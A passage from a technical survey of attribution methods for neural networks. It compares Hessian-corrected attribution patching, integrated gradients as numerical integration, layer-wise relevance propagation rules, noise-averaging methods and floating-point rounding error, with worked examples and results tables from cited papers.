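| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

One correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 rows, by 4% to 92%. The largest reduction is for Gemma-2-2B on years, where the other methods are missing because the model splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens. The next largest is 62%. The paper's summary gives a range of 72% to 90% for attention heads, which matches its figures for the median over all heads and prompts. One correction removed most of a typical head's error, which was already small (4.1% in Pythia-410M), but the heads that matter most to the output improved less.

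The exception is Pythia-410M on names, where one correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a single Taylor step. Consistent with that, the estimate recovered with three or more steps, and the error fell to 18.0% with five. Using more than ten steps improved the estimate little further.

On factual completion, the error stayed above 30% for every model, even with five steps. Taylor error is unlikely to explain all of this, because integrated gradients had almost the same error, and with enough points it should reproduce the measured effect exactly. On the names task in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.3% to 18.5%. More points should have reduced it if integration error were the main problem. The paper does not identify what else causes the error.

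Second derivatives may not be worth computing when the user can run several steps. Each step of the multi-step Hessian method takes two backward passes, which could instead compute two plain gradients, each at the midpoint of a step half as long. For smooth functions, the leading error of this midpoint rule is 16 times smaller than that of the Hessian method. In the example with a patch of 4, four Hessian steps miss the true change by 0.205, while eight midpoint gradients miss it by 0.010. Zhang and Wang compared their Hessian method with integrated gradients at equal compute on nine tasks. The two methods tied on seven, and the Hessian method did slightly better on two.

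Better estimates of the size of effects may barely change the ranking of components. On the names task in GPT-2, the rank correlation with measured effects over all 144 heads was 0.568 before correction and 0.567 afterward. Correction did move some important heads, such as the repeated-word head, which rose from 27th to 12th and had a true rank of 7th. On the years task in GPT-2, using five steps increased the share of the true top five heads that the method found from 70% to 83%.

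### Correcting many components at once

Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the largest models, because each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B needs its own set of points along a line. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. They attribute its speed to computing one Hessian-vector product for all heads together.

Batching of this kind changes the quantity. If $\delta$ contains the patches for all heads, the term for head $i$ is

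$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j ,$$

which includes its interactions with every other head. Activation patching changes one head at a time, so its error involves only $H_{ii}$. Take $M = a_1 a_2$ with both activations at zero. Changing either one to 1 has no effect, and attribution patching correctly gives zero for both. The batched correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to each.

These interactions can be large. Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with the combined size of its interactions in Qwen3-8B on the names task. With all 1,152 heads included, the interactions were 77 times as large as the curvature for the median head. They need not ruin the result, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel, and the correction did reduce the error in Llama-3.1-8B. To isolate each head's own curvature, Zhang and colleagues gave the patches random signs and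 averaged over several products. The interactions then cancel on average but leave noise.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the patched component alone, such as the second derivative $f''(z)$ of a neuron's activation function, is useless as a predictor, although it takes less computation to check. Across three model families, the second derivative of the score was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Correcting the estimate by $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$ gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

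They conclude that most of the error comes from the response of later layers. The chain rule gives both sources. If a neuron with input $z$ has output $u = f(z)$, then

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{du} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{du^2} .$$

The second term contains the curvature of the later layers, which a local check leaves out. The first term contains $dM/du$, the backward signal at the neuron's output, which the local correction also leaves out. Since this signal varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, omitting it could explain much of the failure.

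For single neurons, the paper's measurements suggest that the activation function is the main source of error. Replacing a neuron's input with its value from another prompt has the same effect as replacing its output, because the input determines the output. However, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. The later layers are the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the neuron's nonlinearity, though some may come from the different sizes of the two neuron samples. A user can therefore avoid most of this error by patching outputs, without computing a Hessian.

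An attention head's output has no activation function of its own, so the error in its gradient estimate comes from later layers. Relevance patching addresses this error by changing the rules of the backward pass instead of adding a second-order term.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

One can also measure part of the error directly, with the small sample of exact patches that Zhang and colleagues use.

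For a single prompt, the method makes 256 measurements per layer. It sorts the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates and patches 64 neurons drawn equally from the groups. It adds the median error of this pilot sample to every estimate it has not checked, and uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The method works because errors on the same prompt often have the same sign. In about half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign. The method reduced the mean absolute error in that model by 17% to 26%, depending on the task, compared with using the same time to check the largest estimates. The reduction was 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

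The pilot has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

They also compared the methods on 30 prompts of the names task in Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. The error in this table is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

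| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One Hessian correction for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Four-step correction for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Pilot correction | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

The four-step correction took longer than patching every neuron, which gives exact answers. Patching needs no backward pass, and thousands of small patches can run in batches. Integrated gradients on the 256 selected neurons gave the same error with four points as with eight, so those estimates had already converged. Most of the remaining error came from the thousands of neurons that these methods left uncorrected. Each estimate was only slightly off, but a shared shift could correct many of them at once.

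Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 measurements on 50 prompts, calculated the average error of each attention head they had measured, and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, with no measurements on the new prompts. A correction based on curvature alone reduced it by 46%. That correction leaves out the remainder of the Taylor expansion, and interactions between heads make its estimates noisy.

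On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the learned correction instead raised the error by 52%. If a head's true average error is $e$ and the correction is $c$, the correction helps only if

$$c\,e > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |c| < 2|e| .$$

A correction reduces the error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice as large as the error. The method measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors there may differ from the average over all prompts. The learned correction also takes hundreds or thousands of prompts to save more computation than it uses.

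### Integrated gradients as numerical integration

Integrated gradients evaluates the same kind of integral, along the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For feature $i$, let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the quantity it integrates: the derivative at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, times $x_i - x_i'$. Software replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ points. If each interval uses the gradient at its left end, the error from an interval of length $1/n$ is about $|g_i'|/(2n^2)$. The total is therefore at most about

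$$\frac{\max |g_i'|}{2n} .$$

With $n = 1$, this is the first-order estimate of attribution patching. The midpoint and trapezoid rules are more accurate for smooth functions, with errors that shrink like $1/n^2$.

Users typically take between 20 and 1,000 steps, according to Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*. To judge whether that is enough, they can check the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the attributions and $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps until the gap is below 5%. Swain and Singhi measured it for the image classifier InceptionV3 on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs:

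| Steps | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced points | 71% | 37% | 17% | 6.6% |
| Optimized points | 40% | 22% | 12% | 6.5% |

Even 128 steps left an average gap above 5%. The gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way from the black baseline to the image, where the network begins to respond to the image. Swain and Singhi therefore placed more points there. They chose the schedule using 200 photographs and applied it to all the others. This helped most with few steps and made almost no difference at 128.

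The gap has an exact meaning. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, proved that it equals the error in integrating the sum of the $g_i$. By the chain rule, that sum is the derivative of the score along the line:

$$\sum_i g_i(\alpha) = \frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) .$$

With exact integration, the attributions from integrated gradients sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so any difference comes from the numerical rule. However, this difference measures only the error in the total, while a heat map contains a separate integral for every pixel.

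Errors in single features can cancel completely. Take

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

with the baseline at $(0, 0)$ and the input at $(1, 1)$. Along the line, $g_1 = 1 + 2\alpha$ and $g_2 = -2\alpha$, which always add up to 1. The exact attributions are 2 and $-1$. One step from the left gives 1 and 0, so the second feature seems irrelevant when it actually counts against the output. With $n$ steps, the attributions are $2 - 1/n$ and $-1 + 1/n$. Their sum is exactly 1 at every step count, so the gap is always zero. In general, the gap is only a lower limit on the sum of the absolute errors, as Swain and Singhi point out.

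The same thing can happen in trained networks. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) divides integrated gradients into contributions from single paths through a network. The paper examines all the paths through one neuron for 1,012 images of the digit 3. With eight steps, the completeness gap of the averaged contributions was below 1% of the change in output. Yet for 179 of the images, every path through the neuron contributed exactly zero, because the neuron was off at all eight points. With 16 steps, this happened for 38 images.

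A large gap does not always mean that the ranking is wrong. For every cell in a model of the mouse retina, Liu and colleagues found the same ten strongest paths with 4 steps as with 128, although the gap kept shrinking over that range. The number of steps needed also depends on the model. A vision transformer had a gap of 1.8% at 128 steps and needed 512 to reach 0.2%.

Comparing each attribution at $n$ and $2n$ steps is a better test, because errors in different features cannot cancel. It can still fail to detect an error if both sets of points miss the same narrow region. Liu and colleagues used a version of this test, with 512 steps as the reference for each path.

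Feng and colleagues removed the integration error by building graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, from polynomial operations only. With $L$ blocks that each square their inputs, the derivative along the line is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre integration with $2^{L-1}$ points is exact for such a polynomial. For four blocks, eight points reduced the gap to the level of rounding error. The polynomial networks were less accurate than ordinary ones by under one percentage point on four datasets and slightly more accurate on the fifth. The guarantee does not extend to networks with ReLU, softmax or standard normalization.

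On the same polynomial networks, Feng and colleagues also compared exact integration with ordinary integrated gradients. They scrambled the features of the highest-ranked nodes, or of all the other nodes, and measured how much the prediction changed. The two methods gave nearly identical results, so exact integration did not make the attributions noticeably more faithful.

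## Relevance rules and averaging as ways to steady attributions

Hessian corrections and finer integration both rely on the network's true gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward pass itself. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write it as a product of matrices,

$$R^{(0)} = M_1 M_2 \cdots M_L \, R^{(L)},$$

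where entry $(i, j)$ of $M_l$ is the share of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to unit $i$ in the layer below. These matrices take the place of the transposed Jacobians in backpropagation, so any test of stability has to use them instead.

In a ReLU network, LRP using the $\epsilon$-rule with a negligible $\epsilon$ gives the same result as gradient times input, so it is no steadier. Any improvement has to come from a larger $\epsilon$ or a different rule.

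### The constant in the denominator

In the small worked network at the input $(1.01, 1)$, the hidden unit $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ has the value 0.01, the sum of the contributions $1.01$ and $-1$. The shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore $1.01/0.01 = 101$ and $-1/0.01 = -100$, which add up to 1, as conservation requires. The unit's relevance is only 0.02, so it passes back $2.02$ to $x_1$ and $-2$ to $x_2$.

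With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the denominator doubles, so the unit passes back $1.01$ and $-1$, and half of its relevance disappears. In general, $\epsilon$ limits each share to the size of the contribution divided by $\epsilon$ and absorbs a fraction $\epsilon/(|z| + \epsilon)$ of the relevance.

The constant also softens the switch. As $z_1$ falls toward zero, the plain rule keeps passing $2x_1$ to the first input until the unit turns off, and then passes nothing. With $\epsilon$ it passes

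$$2x_1 \, \frac{z_1}{z_1 + \epsilon},$$

which falls continuously to zero. The jump becomes a ramp about as wide as $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ gives steadier attributions, but it removes more relevance from units whose inputs nearly cancel.

### Conservation does not prevent blow-up

LRP's supporters often cite conservation as a reason to expect stable results. But conservation fixes only the total, and large positive and negative relevances can cancel. Suppose every layer of a ReLU network computes

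$$y_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1,$$

and the input is $(1, 1)$. Each unit then has a value of one half, with contributions of $1$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so its shares are $2$ and $-1$. If we start with a relevance of 1 on the first output, going back through the layers gives

$$(1, 0) \to (2, -1) \to (5, -4) \to (14, -13) \to (41, -40) \to (122, -121).$$

The total is 1 at every layer, while the sum of absolute values triples each time. That sum is the quantity to bound.

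The $\beta$-rule makes a bound possible by treating positive and negative contributions separately. If $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of the contribution from unit $i$, its share is

$$(1 + \beta)\,\frac{c_i^+}{\sum_k c_k^+} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{c_i^-}{\sum_k c_k^-} .$$

Neither denominator involves cancellation. The positive shares add up to $1 + \beta$ and the negative ones to $-\beta$, so the sum of absolute relevances grows by a factor of at most $1 + 2\beta$ per layer, whatever the weights. With $\beta = 1$, this allows the tripling in the example. With $\beta = 0$, also known as the $z^+$-rule, the sum does not grow. Binder and colleagues prove a looser bound, in which the positive relevances add up to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$ after $t$ layers. For $\beta = 1$ and five layers, that is 512, compared with 122 from the argument above.

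Even conservation can fail under the $\beta$-rule. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that a unit may have no negative contributions. Implementations then drop the second term, so with $\beta = 1$ the unit passes back twice the relevance it received.

The $z^+$-rule is also continuous where a ReLU switches. When the input of the example network moves from $(1, 0.99)$ to $(1, 1.01)$, gradient times input jumps from $(3, -0.99)$ to $(1, 1.01)$, but the $z^+$ relevances only change from $(1.02, 0.99)$ to $(1, 1.01)$. Gibaru and Nyiri proved this continuity and measured a similar contrast in VGG-16. A random disturbance with standard deviation $10^{-5}$ changed the plain LRP map by 1.5% and the maps from other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%. A max-pooling unit passes on only its largest input, so all of the rules can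 still jump when a different input becomes the largest.

The $z^+$-rule keeps attributions steady, but for a positive score it cannot show evidence against the prediction. In the repeated-layer example, it gives all the relevance to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, although raising $x_2$ lowers the first output of a single layer.

### Skip connections, normalization and attention

A residual layer adds the outputs of the skip connection and the residual branch, and LRP has to divide the relevance of the sum between them. If the skip connection carries 10 and the branch adds $-9$, dividing in proportion to their contributions gives them 10 and $-9$ times the relevance of the sum. A deep residual network repeats this division at every block, so cancellation between the skip connection and the branch can make relevance blow up even if the rules inside the branches are stable.

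Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, consider two alternatives. One gives half to each path. The other, which they adopted after preliminary experiments, uses absolute values:

$$R_{\text{skip}} = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R, \qquad R_{\text{branch}} = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R .$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_m$ are the outputs of the skip connection and the branch. Both shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the split conserves relevance and cannot enlarge it. In the example they are 0.53 and 0.47, so the branch receives positive relevance even though its contribution lowered the sum. Steady relevances can also end up in the wrong place. Otsuki and colleagues found that their raw maps concentrated too heavily on irrelevant regions, so they round the values to a few levels to spread the relevance out.

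The Jacobian of RMSNorm removes any change along the activation vector $x$, so multiplying it by $x$ gives zero. Gradient times input therefore gives the layer's inputs relevances that always add up to zero, so the method does not conserve relevance. The usual remedy is to treat the factor $\sqrt{D}/\|x\|$ as a constant, which makes the layer linear and restores conservation. The layer's largest possible amplification is $\sqrt{D}/\|x\|$ with or without this change.

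Many LRP methods likewise treat attention weights as constants. This improves stability by removing the part of the response that comes from changes in those weights, which can be the largest part. But the tokens that determined the weights get no credit for doing so.

Conservation also depends on counting every input. Many transformers add a vector for a token's position to the vector for its meaning. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting LRP* that ignoring the position's relevance violates conservation. Suppose the meaning and position vectors have entries 3 and $-2$, and their sum has relevance 1. The token's share is then 3 and the position's is $-2$, so a map that shows only the token overstates the total threefold.

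### Relevance patching

Relevance propagation can also estimate the effects that activation patching measures. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = \delta \cdot \rho .$$

Relevance patching still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass freezes the normalization factor and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio $f(z)/z$. Where a network multiplies two signals, as in the gated feed-forward layers of Qwen2 and Gemma-2, each signal receives half the relevance. The experiments used no special rule for attention.

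When $f(0) = 0$, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is the average slope between zero and $z$, so it predicts the effect of removing an activation exactly, even when the unit is saturated. For the earlier function $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$, the ratio gives $-0.98$ when $a$ moves from 4 to 0, where the gradient gave $-0.07$. But if the patch moves $a$ only from 4 to 1, the true change is $-0.35$, and the gradient's $-0.05$ is closer than the ratio's $-0.74$. Relevance patching thus replaces one approximation error with another, and finding out which is smaller in a real model requires measurement.

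Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompts from the names task. The table shows the correlations with the measured effects, rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, relevance | Attention output, gradient | Attention output, relevance | Feed-forward output, gradient | Feed-forward output, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
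| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
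| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better than the gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, the gradient was good in most models, and in GPT-2 Small it was slightly better than relevance patching. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, relevance patching improved on the gradient for every component but never exceeded 0.62.

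These correlations would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true value, and a few components with large effects can dominate them. In GPT-2 Small, for example, much of the visible disagreement came from the first feed-forward layer, where Nanda had already found linear estimates to be unreliable. Still, the improvement is too large and too consistent across models to dismiss. In a second test, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps.

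### Where relevance diverges from leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures an input's importance by removing it and recording the change in the output. For a linear function without a constant term, LRP gives the same answer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this agreement holds for attention. It compares CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights, with AttnLRP, which splits relevance between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax.

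The relevance that the splitting rule assigns to each input depends on the order of multiplication. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the product is 24. If the network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Removing any one input changes the output by 24 in both cases. On the MNIST digits, You and colleagues then trained small attention networks without softmax, where the same reordering leaves the function unchanged. The AttnLRP attributions for the two orderings had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and $-0.07$.

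You and colleagues also suspect the softmax rule, which comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. For a token with logit $Z_i$ (its attention score before the softmax) and attention weight $A_i$, the rule is

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \Big( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big).$$

Suppose two tokens both have a logit of 20, so each has an attention weight of one half. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the rule gives the logits relevances of $10$ and $-10$. The total relevance falls from 1 to 0, while the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 20. If both logits were zero, the attention weights would still be one half, but both logit relevances would be zero. The rule is neither conservative nor bounded, and its results depend on a constant that can be added to every logit without changing the softmax output.

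In BERT, a 12-layer transformer, freezing the attention weights raised the average correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.26. The gains came mostly from the middle and later layers. CP-LRP bypasses both the softmax rule and the split between weights and values, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

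Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference, because it removes each word on its own. In a test that removed words from IMDB reviews cumulatively, both versions of LRP separated relevant from irrelevant words about twice as well as leave-one-out did.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Taylor expansion of the softmax but limits its effect on the backward signal. An ordinary gradient adds the signals from an attention head's queries, keys and values. This method instead takes their weighted average, with weights that add up to 1, to keep the signal from exploding. Averaging reduces the signal's growth but does not bound it, because each path can still amplify the signal. The softmax step does not conserve relevance, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the method had the best combined faithfulness score of ten methods on all three datasets.

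### What averaging estimates

Averaging leaves the backward pass alone and runs it many times. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla F(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If one component of the gradient has variance $s^2$ across noisy copies, its average over $m$ copies has variance $s^2/m$, because the draws are independent. The typical error is then $s/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

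As $m$ grows, the average approaches the gradient of a different function,

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[F(x + \epsilon)],$$

provided that $F$ is continuous. SmoothGrad therefore explains the score averaged over a neighbourhood, not the score at the input itself. This can be exactly what a user wants. Take the earlier functions $\tanh(50x)$ and $0.05\sin(1000x)$, which both have a slope of 50 at zero. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the smoothed slope is about 41 for the first and practically zero for the second, which matches how they behave over that distance. For the second function, however, an average of 100 samples still has a typical error of about 3.5.

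In a ReLU network, the noise also has to be large enough to move some samples out of the original input's linear region, the set of inputs for which the same units are on. The gradient is constant within each region, so if every sample stays in the original one, the average equals the original gradient.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, tested this using a related method. SmoothTaylor draws points $z$ around the input and averages the first-order Taylor terms that lead back to $x$:

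$$R_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big(x_i - z_i^{(k)}\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(z^{(k)}\big), \qquad z^{(k)} = x + \epsilon_k .$$

They applied it to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highest-ranked regions with random pixels and computed the area under the curve of the falling class score, so lower values are better. With 100 samples, the results were:

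| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 23.45 | 23.60 | 23.90 | 22.03 | 21.24 | 21.25 | 21.88 | 23.54 |
| ResNet152 | 23.00 | 23.14 | 23.46 | 21.44 | 20.83 | 21.00 | 22.16 | 24.48 |

Very small noise hardly helped, and very large noise moved the samples too far from the photograph. The best noise was about as large as a typical normalized pixel value, so the successful maps describe a wide neighbourhood around the photograph.

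There is another reason for the failure at small noise. With Gaussian noise, the expected SmoothTaylor attribution is

$$-\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F_\sigma}{\partial x_i^2},$$

a second derivative of the smoothed score. For a linear function it is zero, and the computed map contains only sampling noise multiplied by the gradient. SmoothTaylor therefore answers a different question from SmoothGrad, despite the similar formulas.

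With 200 samples and $\sigma = 0.3$, SmoothTaylor scored 21.13 on DenseNet121, compared with 23.63 for integrated gradients from a black baseline. Goh and colleagues did nearly as well, at 21.43, by averaging integrated gradients over 20 random baselines, but this required 1,000 gradient computations per image instead of 200 and produced rougher maps. The improvement over the black baseline was somewhat smaller on ResNet152, which they tentatively attribute to less shattering in residual networks.

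They also chose the noise separately for each image. Choosing it to minimize the faithfulness score, where lower is better, reduced that score to 19.55 on DenseNet121, though some improvement was guaranteed because they used the same measure for selection and evaluation. Choosing it for smoothness gave the smoothest maps but worsened the faithfulness score to 22.14. On ResNet152, choosing for smoothness gave a score of 22.52, almost as bad as integrated gradients from a black baseline (22.87). Tuning the noise until the map looks clean can therefore make the map less faithful.

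### How many samples relevance needs

The same averaging works for relevance maps. Binder and colleagues combined their bounds with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent quantities strays from its mean. If a relevance always lies in an interval of width $w$, the average is within $t$ of its expected value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

$$m \ge \frac{w^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta} .$$

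For the $\beta$-rule with $\beta = 0$ and a total relevance of 1, $w$ is 1 at any depth and for any weights. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes 738 samples. But the average relevance per pixel in a $224 \times 224$ image is only 0.00002, and guaranteeing an error that small would take billions of samples. The theory gives a reason to expect faster convergence when the rule limits cancellation, but the sample counts it produces are of little practical use.

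Binder and colleagues ran a more direct test with three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they computed two independent average maps, each from 25 to 100 copies altered with Gaussian noise or changes in color and brightness, and measured the distance between the two. Before rescaling, this distance was between 52 and 78,000 times as large for gradient-based maps as for the $\beta$-rule. Most of the difference comes from the scale of the maps, since LRP starts from a fixed total of 1 while gradients have no fixed size.

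The advantage was much smaller when every average was rescaled to length 1. Distances for gradient-based maps were 2.1 to 8.7 times as large as for $\beta = 0$, and 0.9 to 3.5 times as large as for $\beta = 1$. Another common rule, LRP-$\gamma$, gives extra weight to positive contributions but still divides by a sum in which terms can cancel. On the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny, it converged more slowly than the gradient, with ratios from 0.2 to 0.8. Binder and colleagues had not checked whether their bound for this rule applied. Relevance propagation can reduce the need for averaging, but the benefit depends on the rule and the architecture.

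### Networks with jumps

Some networks are not continuous. A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. With hard routing, a tiny change in the input can change the router's choice and make the output jump.

Gibaru and Nyiri give an example with one input $z$. The router sends positive $z$ to an expert that computes $z + 1$ and negative $z$ to one that computes $2z - 1$. The output jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero, so it has no derivative there. They follow Filippov's treatment of discontinuous differential equations and assign this point every output between $-1$ and $1$. They also pair each expert's output at zero with its slope, giving $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and allow all mixtures of the two pairs. Away from zero, the definition reduces to the ordinary output and derivative.

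They then define relevance without using derivatives. A relevance flow assigns a number to every connection, and at each hidden unit the flow in from above must equal the flow out below. They select the flow whose proportions at each unit are closest to a chosen reference, measured by relative entropy. The solution is plain LRP if the reference is the list of signed forward contributions, and the $z^+$-rule if it contains only the positive ones. Other rules, including new ones, come from changing the reference or measuring the entropy differently.

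This is an optimal-transport problem, which means finding the best way to move a fixed amount from one place to another. Conservation becomes an explicit constraint, and the reference determines everything else. Gibaru and Nyiri note that their theorem does not identify a best reference or guarantee a faithful result. The formulation also does not remove the blow-up, because with signed contributions the shares can still be 101 and $-100$. Their experiments used VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, neither of which contains hard routing.

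Even a well-defined relevance can miss how strongly the input affects the output near a jump. At $z = 0.001$ the output is 1.001, and plain LRP through the chosen expert assigns 0.001 to the input and 1 to the expert's constant term. Yet moving the input by 0.002 across the jump would lower the output by 2. The input has this effect through the router, which receives no relevance.

Averaging gradients does not help here. At $z = 0$, half the noisy copies have a slope of 1 and half a slope of 2, so the average is 1.5 for any amount of noise. But the jump adds $2/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ to the smoothed function's slope, so its true slope is about 9.5 when $\sigma = 0.1$. One can estimate this slope by comparing the outputs at randomly shifted inputs, an approach Metz and colleagues discuss for chaotic simulations, because the jump affects the outputs but is missing from the gradients.

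## Rounding error in the forward and backward pass

The errors discussed so far would also occur on a computer with perfect arithmetic. Real computers keep a fixed number of significant bits and round each result to the nearest number they can store:

$$\mathrm{fl}(x) = x(1 + \eta), \qquad |\eta| \le u .$$

The limit $u$, called the machine precision, is $2^{-8}$ (about 0.4%) for bf16 and $2^{-11}$ (0.05%) for fp16, both 16-bit formats. It is $2^{-24}$ (0.000006%) for fp32 and $2^{-53}$ for the 64-bit format fp64.

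A small relative error can still destroy the part of a number that matters. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an example in Pythia-70M, whose logits (its scores for possible next tokens) share a large offset that has no effect on the probabilities. The median logit is 1,061, while the top two typically differ by only 0.73. Between 1,024 and 2,048, bf16 can store only multiples of 8, so rounding often erases the difference between the top two. The model's loss was 4.55 in fp32 and 6.68 in bf16. With bf16 weights and fp32 arithmetic it was 4.56, so bf16 arithmetic caused nearly all of the increase.

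This rounding would also distort the results of activation patching, the usual reference for checking attributions. If the score is the difference between two such logits, the measured effect of a patch can only be a multiple of 8. Attribution patching avoids this particular problem because the gradient of the difference depends on the output weights, not the rounded logits.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In bf16, $256 + 1$ rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256, but adding $1 + 1$ first gives 258. As *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains, different hardware adds numbers in different orders, so the same model and input can give slightly different results. Results can also vary between runs on the same machine. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) found that some GPU operations add in an unpredictable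 order, and that training with them produced different weights on every run.

### How an error passes through the layers

Let $E_l$ be the error in the activations after layer $l$. Each layer passes on the error it receives and adds some rounding $r_l$ of its own:

$$E_l \approx J_l E_{l-1} + r_l .$$

Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, prove the matching bound for a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $K$. To first order, the error is at most $Ku\|x\|$ from rounding the input plus $u\|f(x)\|$ from rounding the result. Over a whole network, the errors add up to

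$$E_L \approx \sum_{l=1}^{L} J_L \cdots J_{l+1}\, r_l .$$

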